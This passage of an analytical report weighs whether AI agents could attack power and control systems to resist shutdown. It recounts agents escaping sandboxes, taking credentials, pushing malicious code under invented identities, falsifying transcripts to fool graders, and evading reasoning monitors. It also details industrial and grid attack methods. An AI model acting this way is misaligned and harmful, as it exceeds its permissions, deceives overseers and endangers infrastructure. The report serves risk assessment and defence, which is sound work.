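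Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. But newer monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Such monitors work best when an agent writes openly about what it is doing, as OpenAI's agents mostly did.

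### The UK AI Security Institute's case

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they did not have to bypass any barrier to reach it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

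In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

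In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. As at OpenAI, this may have encouraged the agents to go further. But AISI notes that agents also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days. At OpenAI, the first runs were stopped eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. In all three organisations, an agent would have had time to prepare for a shutdown. CyberScoop also reported that a second organisation besides AISI had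 disclosed unsanctioned actions by AI models.

### Did any agent touch power systems or resist being stopped?

The primary reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and METR describe no agent that reached power, cooling or building systems, and none that acted to prevent people from stopping it.

In the closest case in METR's account, an agent held a stolen key to Hugging Face's cloud that it could have used to restart or delete running servers. It decided not to, citing ethical risks, but went on using other stolen credentials. The key controlled servers through cloud software and gave no access to the electrical supply.

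Many of OpenAI's agents were also willing to end their own runs. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them, because the results would help other agents cheat. One agent hesitated over such an experiment and tried to postpone it by two hours, but seems to have agreed in the end. Other agents passed on their notes when they were running out of time. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, but it suggests that a group of agents could keep a project going after people had stopped any one of them.

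The absence of shutdown resistance in these reports is limited evidence that the agents would not resist, for two reasons. First, unlike the models in the shutdown experiments, the agents were not warned before operators ended their runs, so they had little opportunity to resist. Second, some of the evidence comes only from the companies. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for what its agents did with cluster access on 19 July. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it.

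The records are open to some doubt. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, so that a transcript showed one command while the system ran another. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's evidence is more specific and includes a test in which the transcript shows a false result. All the falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to deceive the automated grader. Still, an agent could use the same ability to hide other things from its operators. OpenAI also reports in its timeline that some components created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but it does not explain who deleted them or why.

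The firmest lesson is that agents can obtain credentials and administrator rights that nobody granted them, and can find flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. The agents in these incidents did so while pursuing assigned tasks, so an agent could acquire the access needed to tamper with power equipment without wanting to survive. They also collected access without knowing exactly how they would use it. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent searching this way could find a login for power-management software by chance. However, all of this happened on ordinary servers and cloud systems, so it doesn't show whether agents are skilled with industrial equipment.

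No published case combines shutdown resistance with an intrusion of this kind.

### Whether later models behave better

Newer models do better in tests that imitate the incidents. Anthropic recreated the kind of challenge that Mythos 5 had faced, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test does not establish what they would do on the real internet.

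Anthropic also set tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 was again the most prone of the tested models to leave the sandbox. Anthropic cautions that uncertainty about its test set-up makes it hard to know how concerning the newer models' remaining misbehaviour is.

In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. Companies do not always use those protections in internal research, where their most capable models often run first.

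Even if only a small share of agents go outside their sandboxes, that can matter when a developer runs many at once. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands in July. If 1% of 20,000 agents did so, that would be 200 agents. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found the first way into the company's servers, and hundreds of others joined in within hours of learning of it.

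## Tests of AI agents against industrial control systems

Tampering with a UPS or a breaker takes skill with operational technology. Security specialists have long regarded this skill as scarce, and the intrusions of 2026 did not test it. By the end of 2026, several organisations had tested whether AI models have this skill, and investigators had examined a real intrusion in which people used AI models against a water utility.

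### Why knowledge of the plant matters

Factories, waterworks and power stations run much of their machinery through programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors, open valves and start pumps. PLCs communicate in protocols that office networks rarely use. A message may only write a number to a numbered memory slot, and whether that slot holds a pump speed or an alarm limit depends on how engineers set up the plant. Firmware differs even between similar controllers from one manufacturer, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. An intruder usually lacks the source code and cannot easily see what is happening inside the device.

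Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt them.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that attackers mostly lack knowledge of the industrial process, while access and motive are far more common. It mainly contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder also had to know which settings would ruin a compressor. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants, was much less effective. It could spread on USB drives, but an error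 made it delete itself, and the part meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure only added text to a file.

The same article describes fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that silently corrupted engineering simulations. It interfered only with certain calculations, some of them typical of nuclear weapon design, and few people would have had the expertise to know which ones to pick.

A handful of cases can't establish a general rule, and some damaging attacks require little knowledge of the industrial process. In 2026, suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water utilities in twelve US states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they changed passwords and temporarily kept operators from monitoring their systems. As a result, some utilities suspended water service or had to deal with sewage floods. Help Net Security also reports that attackers believed to be linked to Iran put false data on operators'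 screens without exploiting any software flaw.

How much an agent would need to know depends on its aim. Causing an outage takes the least knowledge, since many kinds of mistake would cause one. To hide its electricity use, an agent would need to know what normal readings look like. Keeping its own servers powered is the hardest, because the equipment has to keep working while rejecting its operators' commands.

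### What each test measured

Four organisations published results in 2026, each covering a different part of an attack on an industrial control system. AISI built Cooling Tower, a simulated network with an industrial control system, and reports its latest results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory (Townsend 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The cybersecurity company Frenos tested only planning; Sabin covers its results. A researcher at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack on one PLC made by WAGO to a similar PLC.

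| Test | Task | Starting point | Human help | Did equipment move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Complete a seven-step attack on a simulated control system | Access to a small, undefended network | None: the agents worked autonomously | No, the equipment was simulated |
| Booz Allen | Meet the objectives of eight laboratory scenarios | In the timed case, a breach at the network's outer edge | Not established | Yes |
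| Frenos | Plan complete attacks without carrying them out | Information about the targets | A simple program guided the models through their tasks | No |
| Forescout, WAGO controller | Adapt a known attack from one controller to another | A working attack on the first model, plus the second model's firmware and a physical unit | Extensive | No, but the model permanently disabled the controller |

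Booz Allen, Frenos and Forescout all sell security services or products, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. Forescout still reports its model's failures in detail.

### Crossing the office network

Control equipment usually sits behind an office network, so an outside intruder has to get through that network first. The seven steps of Cooling Tower cover both getting through the office network and attacking the control equipment. In AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

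The same models made clearer progress on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. With equal amounts of computation, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would have taken a human expert about six hours. Using ten times as much computation improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

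In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be much lower or higher. The successful version was newer than the one AISI had tested before. AISI points out that capability can jump between versions of the same model, so an operator who relies on an earlier test may underestimate the agent it is running.

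Before that success, GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos had both failed at Cooling Tower. The Decoder reports that they got stuck on the office-network steps, not on the control system itself, so their failures are poor evidence that industrial equipment was too hard for them. The successes are also somewhat weaker evidence of what the models could do in a real plant, because the simulation had no active defenders and actions that would have set off a real plant's alarms had no consequences.

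The May result is the latest known for Cooling Tower, but AISI has since tested newer models on a much harder office network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the results, which AISI released on 1 December 2026. Despite its name, the Zero Energy range simulates the network of a commercial research company, not a power plant. AISI planted no route for the agents to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still gained the control they were asked to gain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

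The conditions here also favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, no security staff responded, and one of the usual Windows protections was disabled. A misconfigured router also gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. But AISI expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

If the office network was the main obstacle for models on Cooling Tower, these newer models would probably do considerably better there. They would also have enough time in some real situations. In AISI's July incident, staff took up to three days to notice unauthorised activity, several times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy.

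### Recognising a control system and planning an attack

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. The industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the utility's case and described it in *AI in the Breach*.

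A human attacker chose the victim and gave the instructions. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program for use inside the network, while the GPT models mainly analysed the data that came back. The attacker breached the utility's office network in January and then had Claude survey it. During the survey, Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial one. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment, and the attacker had shown no earlier interest in it. Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and looked into ways to get through it to the industrial network.

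Claude tried many passwords against the server, but none worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the operational technology. The attacker did steal data from the office systems.

The Monterrey case is more relevant to the access condition than to skill with equipment. It suggests that an agent gathering credentials without a definite plan, as many of OpenAI's agents did, might recognise a login for power-management software if it found one.

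Help Net Security goes further and argues that a model able to recognise an industrial gateway supplies the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. That seems too strong, because a model can know that a server leads to pumps without knowing what would damage them, and Claude never got far enough in Monterrey to need to know that. Dragos concluded that current models added no new industrial capabilities but made industrial systems more visible to attackers who were already inside an office network. That conclusion is about what real attackers had been seen doing, so later laboratory results can show that models are capable of more but can't refute it.

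People have since used AI more directly against controllers. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were targeting Siemens PLCs with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies called this an "evolution" in capabilities (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). As in Monterrey, humans decided to carry out the attacks.

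Frenos tested the step after recognition, working out how to achieve a specific effect. It ran almost 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. The others did far worse. The strongest foreign open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) succeeded 36.2% of the time, and the strongest American open-weight model 5.2%. Three models that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded 17.9% to 31.9% of the time.

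Sabin reports that Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check whether the top-scoring models are the newest ones. A low score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refused to answer. The 90% figure is evidence against the idea that models cannot reason about industrial systems, but Frenos supplied the information about the targets, which a real intruder would have to gather. A plan that looks complete can also fail if a device behaves differently from its manual.

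An AI agent can carry out an attack quickly when people prepare its tools. In summer 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce an attack on a model of a water treatment plant in three hours instead of weeks. According to Anthropic, one of the researchers' tools failed during a run, and Claude found another known way to do the same thing. The obstacle was a Windows security feature, so this example shows resourcefulness with an ordinary computer rather than with industrial equipment.

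### Moving physical equipment

Booz Allen's tests are the strongest public evidence that AI models can go beyond planning and simulation. According to Townsend, the models met every objective in all eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they went from a breach at the network's outer edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that the 16 minutes covered both breaching the networks and manipulating the equipment. On either account, a person who had to be called in would probably have arrived too late to stop the models.

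The models were unfamiliar with the industrial systems, which weakens the argument that a lack of process knowledge holds attackers back. If people take years to acquire that knowledge but a model can learn to navigate an unfamiliar system in minutes, the need for such knowledge will protect plants less than it used to.

The significance of success in all eight scenarios depends on how hard the objectives were, and the figures do not show how much people guided the models. A laboratory can also be simpler than a plant that engineers have extended for thirty years. A controller moves machinery when it receives a valid command, so an intruder who can send one may start a motor without knowing what the motor is for. It is considerably harder to achieve a chosen effect and maintain it while staff try to reverse it.

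An attacker can also operate equipment without altering its firmware. Forescout notes that in several well-known industrial attacks, intruders manipulated controllers through the same protocols that engineers use. This matters for shutdown resistance because staff can counter an agent's ordinary command to a UPS by sending the opposite one, but if the agent has altered the firmware, the UPS might ignore their commands or falsely report that it has obeyed them.

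### Running new code on a controller

Forescout's test is the closest public case to tampering with firmware. Its researchers had an attack that ran their own code on one WAGO controller, and they tested whether AI could adapt it to a similar controller. They gave Claude the original attack, a copy of the second controller's firmware, analysis tools and a connection to a real unit. Claude worked interactively with a researcher and could ask for help.

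Claude navigated the firmware and soon crashed the controller, but getting the controller to run new code took much longer. Claude spent a lot of time on wrong hypotheses and unrelated parts of the firmware, and several sessions filled the model's working memory before it understood the problem. The researcher switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6, told it where to concentrate and helped it interpret the firmware. The session for this final stage lasted 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Daniel dos Santos, who heads research at Forescout's Vedere Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously".

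After overcoming the main obstacle, Claude produced two working versions within 12 minutes. Both made the controller send a simple message over the network, but neither moved any machinery. The researchers then asked Claude to turn this into lasting remote control of the device. While testing increasingly complex code, Claude wrote to a part of the memory it should have left alone, which permanently disabled the controller.

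Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the controller working. That comparison may already be out of date, because Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and later models are much better at some of the skills involved. AISI's set of shorter cybersecurity tasks includes reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at the six longest tasks in the set, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours. A newer model would probably need less human guidance on the WAGO controller, although no published result shows how much less.

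Better reasoning would not remove every difficulty. Claude could not inspect the controller while it was running, so it had to learn from how the device behaved after each attempt, including whether it crashed. A stronger model may need fewer attempts, but a single bad attempt on this kind of equipment can make further attempts impossible.

### From a controller to an inverter or a UPS

None of the published results concerns the firmware of an inverter or a UPS. These devices resemble the WAGO controller in that they contain small embedded computers and their manufacturers usually keep the source code private. But their firmware leaves less room for error because it times electronic switches that carry the full load, and a mistake may trip or damage the equipment within a fraction of a second.

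Forescout also gave Claude an expendable controller. An agent in a data centre would have to experiment on a UPS that supplies somebody's servers, possibly its own, unless it could find or build an accurate simulation. If it disabled an inverter as Claude disabled the controller, the bypass could keep the servers on, but the agent would have destroyed the battery backup it needed to survive a disconnection.

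Such accidents would matter less to an agent that only wanted to cause outages, because permanently disabling a device, as Claude did unintentionally, can serve that goal. The public tests are therefore stronger evidence that an agent could cause disruption than that it could keep its own power on.

Standardisation could help an agent with either aim. If all 160 UPS modules in the design by Challa and colleagues were the same model, an attack developed for one might work on the rest. Forescout expects AI to make it easier to adapt an attack across many related devices. Using identical modules would also spread an undetected mistake from one to all of them.

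AISI's ranges also had no active defenders, and Forescout's researcher was helping the model. In a real shutdown, staff would be working against the agent, and they could walk to the breakers and cut the power. Even a perfect score in the laboratory would not show that an agent could keep a UPS running when staff wanted it off.

Forescout sees a more immediate danger in an agent that has permission to operate physical equipment and makes a mistake than in one that decides to attack a controller. A misaligned agent with the same permission would not need to break in, because it would already have the access that the Monterrey attacker failed to get.

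## Attacks on the power grids of Ukraine and Poland

The attacks on power systems in Ukraine and Poland are the best public evidence of how long intruders need to reach power equipment, what damaged firmware does to it, and how quickly people can recover control by hand, although humans planned and ran them. Investigators link the attacks to Russian state groups. Unlike the AI models in the laboratory tests, which nobody was working against, the hackers faced staff who were trying to get their equipment back.

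### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The official account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, relies on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations. The US team could not independently review the technical evidence, but many of the interviews and documents supported one another. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

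The attackers had started about nine months earlier. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) describes emails from March 2015 that looked like official letters from the energy ministry. Employees who opened the attachments and allowed them to run let malware into the office network. The attackers then collected passwords, explored the network for months and used stolen logins to reach the control system. Ukraine's deputy energy minister told Reuters that the attackers had gathered information for at least six months, according to VOA's *Ukraine Sees Russian Hand in Cyberattacks on Power Grid*.

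*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw. Remote logins seem to have required only a password, and apparently nobody was monitoring the control network. According to the study, the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and close coordination rather than their tools.

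At about 3:30 p.m., the attackers took over the operators' screens and began opening breakers. The operators could see the cursor moving but could not stop it. At 4:10 p.m., staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to a second one. Staff then shut down the whole control system, and finally the remote connection. Another company blocked remote access in time to save only one substation. An AI agent with a spare set of credentials could similarly keep its access after an operator revokes the first set.

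The attackers had also prepared several ways to slow the recovery. They uploaded corrupted firmware to the devices that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment, and the manufacturer could not repair them. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges", because even an operator with a working computer could no longer send commands across. Both organisations are highly confident that the attackers had tested the firmware on their own equipment. The attackers also erased files on the companies' computers and flooded call centres with automated calls.

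The attackers' interference with backup power is the detail most relevant to data centres. At the Kyiv company, they used the UPS's remote management interface to schedule a shutdown of power to the servers. At a company in western Ukraine, they did the same to the telephone exchange. CISA believes they wanted to obstruct the restoration of power. They did not need to change the UPS firmware, because scheduling a shutdown is an ordinary function of the interface.

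The companies restored power within six hours by sending technicians to the substations to operate the equipment by hand. Whitehead and colleagues put the lost load at just over 130 megawatts, not much more than a single large data centre draws today. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the country's power system as low, but all three companies were still operating under constraints when CISA published its account two months after the attack.

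### Ukraine, 2016 and 2022

A year later, on 17 December 2016, an attack on one substation caused a blackout in Kyiv. Malware sent the harmful commands with little human involvement, which had not happened before in an attack on a grid, according to *Anatomy of an attack* (2019). OT Security Notes' *Industroyer* (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts the loss at about 200 megawatts for one hour. Dragos found that the attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, which could have exposed equipment to physical damage, but that part of the attack failed. SecurityWeek reports that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher who reassessed the case, thinks the attackers were also hoping for wider outages.

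In April 2022, during the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers set up a new version of the same malware to open breakers at eight high-voltage substations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023) estimates that the attack would have left more than two million people without power if it had succeeded. The attackers had been inside the company's networks for at least 51 days. They scheduled the malware to run at 5:10 p.m. on 8 April and a program to erase its traces to run ten minutes later. The defenders probably realised what was happening just before the malware sent its commands, and they stopped the attack.

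Staff could have noticed the attack sooner. The laboratory's analysts listed 224 signs that the attackers' preparations could have produced, and judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 122 of them. The list is partly hypothetical because nobody knows how the attackers first got in or how they reached the control network.

The October 2022 attack caused an outage on the same day that Russia began several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) investigated it for the security company Mandiant. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, they attribute the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence. The group had been in the victim's network since June and may have had access to the substation control system for up to three months. It used a tool that came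 with the control software, probably to open breakers at the substations. The investigators think the group may have developed this method in only two months. It may then have held the method ready for up to three weeks, perhaps waiting for the missile strikes.

The later attacks were simpler than the first. In 2015 the attackers disabled backup supplies, communication devices and telephones along with the grid, whereas in October 2022 they did little in the control system beyond sending commands. Proska and colleagues suggest that the faster pace of wartime operations explains the change. In all three attacks that caused a blackout, the attackers cut the power by sending commands that the equipment was built to carry out. Damaged firmware only delayed the recovery.

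### Poland's wind and solar sites

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturer and a combined heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers made no demands and aimed only to destroy.

The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These are normally unstaffed, and the grid operator monitors and controls them remotely. Each had a firewall with a login page that was open to the internet and required only a password. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen login may have worked on several of the firewalls. The attackers reset every firewall and erased its records, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly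 how they got in.

Inside, the attackers found many devices that still had their default passwords. At most of the farms, they uploaded corrupted firmware to the controllers that the grid operator uses to communicate with the site. The controllers then restarted repeatedly and never became usable. Some of them could check whether new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched this check on. At two sites, the attackers also deleted essential files from protection relays, which shut down and could not restart.

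The attackers had prepared at least part of the attack in advance. The corrupted firmware was based on a version that none of the affected farms used, so they had probably obtained it elsewhere. They had also automated some of the destruction, but when the attack on one device failed, the automated process did not continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity because the turbines and solar panels could run without the damaged controllers, which carried commands and measurements. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. CERT Polska's list of damaged devices does not include the solar inverters, which manufacturers can often reach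 by a separate route.

### Two heat and power plants

The larger of the two plants the attackers targeted supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network since at least March 2025. They stole passwords, took a particular interest in industrial control systems and eventually obtained the plant's entire database of user accounts. CERT Polska thinks the intruders in the spring and in December were probably the same people, but could not fully confirm it.

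On 29 December, the attackers launched a wiper, a program that destroys files, across the plant's office network. It had started on more than 100 machines when security software detected it altering decoy files and blocked it. The attackers tried again later that day with a modified version and failed again. The heat supply continued. The same security software had reported a likely attempt to steal passwords months before the attack.

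AI played a small part in the campaign. A language model probably wrote most of the wiper that the attackers used against the manufacturer. CERT Polska found that the wiper's method of overwriting only parts of each file, apparently meant to save time, was considerably slower than overwriting everything.

Details of the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became public only on 8 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant* (2026) notes that Poland's prime minister had said in January that two plants were attacked. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. The wind farm and the plant both communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. From the wind farm,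 the attackers reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and through it the rest of the plant's control network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used such a route, although similar configurations are common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

The attackers explored the plant's network from 18 December. Early on 29 December, they stopped several industrial controllers and set passwords on them so the operators could not restart or reprogram them. At about 7 a.m., a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The attackers also made ten communication devices unreachable.

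This attack came closer than the others to an intruder keeping an owner from controlling its equipment, but it did not last long. The operators began recovering at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers to their factory settings, which removed the passwords, and reloaded the programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' records, which made the investigation harder.

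Before leaving, the attackers damaged the controller they had entered through. It would not start even after the plant did a factory reset, and CERT Polska's laboratory could not recover any data from it.

The attackers also tried to reach several variable-frequency drives, which are power electronics that control the speed of motors and, like a UPS, contain an inverter. They connected to two of them, but nobody has established what they did there, if anything. Their attempts on drives of another make failed, most likely because the attackers had not studied those drives well enough. This fits the laboratory evidence that reaching a device is easier than knowing how to use it.

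### The dispute over who was responsible

CERT Polska attributes the Polish attacks to Static Tundra, a group also known as Berserk Bear. The Hacker News reports that analysts connect this group to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos instead blame Sandworm with moderate confidence.

CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers the attackers worked from largely matched those of Static Tundra. ESET instead compared the wiper with earlier programs that it attributes to Sandworm, and also considered the group's record of attacking energy companies. CERT Polska sees some resemblance in the code but considers it too general to identify the attackers. Both could be partly right if, as ESET allows, another group did the preparatory work for Sandworm.

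Either way, the attackers probably had a state's resources, and they still relied on default passwords. The dispute suggests that it might be hard to recognise an AI agent as the source of such an attack. Expert teams with months of access to the evidence disagree about which humans were responsible, and when Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, it did not know that AI agents from OpenAI were behind it.

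### Preparation, detection and recovery

The five attacks with the fullest public record differ a good deal in how they ended.

| Attack | Known time in the network beforehand | Physical effect | How people noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About nine months | 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Operators saw breakers opening on their screens | Crews operated substations by hand |
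| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least 51 days | None | Defenders recognised the attack, probably at the last moment | No outage to recover from |
| Poland, wind and solar farms | Three weeks at one or more sites, possibly longer | Generation continued without remote control | Grid operators lost contact with the farms | Harder because some devices no longer started |
| Poland, larger plant | Up to nine months | None | Security software caught the wiper | Software stopped the damage partway |
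| Poland, smaller plant | 11 days | A turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Staff saw the shutdown but suspected a contractor | Factory resets and backups |

In both countries, the attackers made much of their progress using stolen, shared or default passwords. AI agents were also good at finding and using credentials in the intrusions of 2026. At a site as poorly protected as the Polish substations, an agent that only wanted to cause damage might therefore need less skill with industrial equipment than the laboratory tests suggest.

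The attackers were in these networks for months, but they spent some of that time waiting for a suitable moment, such as the missile strikes of 2022, rather than working on the attacks. An AI agent could probably do the technical part faster. But it would not choose the date of its own shutdown, so it would have to prepare early and then stay hidden for as long as its operators left it running.

The speed of recovery depended heavily on whether staff were already on site. In Ukraine in 2015, technicians had to travel to dozens of substations, and customers waited up to six hours for power. At the smaller Polish plant, staff were already there and began restoring the controllers about half an hour after the turbine stopped. Most large data centres also have staff on site.

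Recovery also depended on whether people could work without the control system. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. These are respondents' own estimates, not test results, and some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their operations going. Still, the survey suggests many operators could get through an outage like Ukraine's in 2015 but would struggle if an attacker disabled their controls for a week. After the Polish attacks, CISA advised operators to plan for devices that stop working altogether, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

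Turning off a data centre by hand is much easier than running a power grid by hand. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand around the clock with people at every important substation, whereas staff who want to stop an AI agent have to open the right breakers once and keep them open. The survey is therefore a reason to worry about an agent that attacks the grid, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent could protect its own power supply.

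CISA had already advised after the 2015 attack that emergency plans should assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The advice was meant for attacks by humans, but it would also suit a data centre where a misaligned agent might control the power-management software.

### How far the comparison with an AI agent holds

The attackers in Ukraine and Poland wanted to cut power or to stop operators from monitoring and controlling their equipment. None of them tried to keep a particular load running against its owner's will, which is harder. The corrupted firmware in Poland only had to fail, whereas firmware that kept a UPS running and ignored its owner's commands would have to do nearly everything the original firmware did.

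The devices that owners are known to have been unable to restore had stopped working altogether. The attackers had locked the plant's controllers without damaging them, and the owner regained control after a reset. These cases are few, but they suggest that an intruder can stop an owner from using a device more easily than take control of it.

The Polish wind and solar farms are a partial exception. The attackers cut off remote control for the people responsible for them without any special knowledge of turbines, and the farms kept running. Equipment that loses contact with its control room often stays in its current state. If the only plan for disconnecting a data centre is to send a command to an unstaffed substation, a similar loss of contact could delay the shutdown until someone gets there to open the breaker by hand. The loss of contact would also alert the utility.

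The interference with UPS units in 2015 is better evidence that an agent could hinder the people trying to stop it, because their computers and telephones also depend on backup power. Interfering with these units would be risky for an agent in the same building, since its own servers might rely on them.

These attacks give mixed evidence on whether an agent could deter a shutdown by threatening a blackout. With about nine months of preparation, a state-backed group cut off a modest amount of power for a few hours. In Poland, losing every farm that the attackers reached would not have endangered the grid. A government that knew this might go ahead with the shutdown despite the risk. The April 2022 attempt and the attempt on the larger Polish plant had far more serious aims, and a credible threat to the heating of half a million people in a snowstorm would be hard to ignore. Both attempts failed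 because defenders intervened in time. An agent that announced such a threat would give defenders even more time, since they would know to look for it.

None of these attackers is known to have falsified power readings, which an agent would need to do to hide its electricity use. However, the attackers at the larger plant did hide their activity by giving a new firewall rule a name that resembled a legitimate one and turning off the recording of the traffic it allowed. Contractors happened to be doing maintenance at the smaller plant on the day of the attack, so the company assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated only because it already knew about the other attacks that day, and it announced the true cause more than seven months later. Staff at a data centre who saw a UPS behaving strangely would probably also suspect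 a fault or a technician before they suspected an AI agent.

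## Solar inverters and batteries that vendors can control remotely

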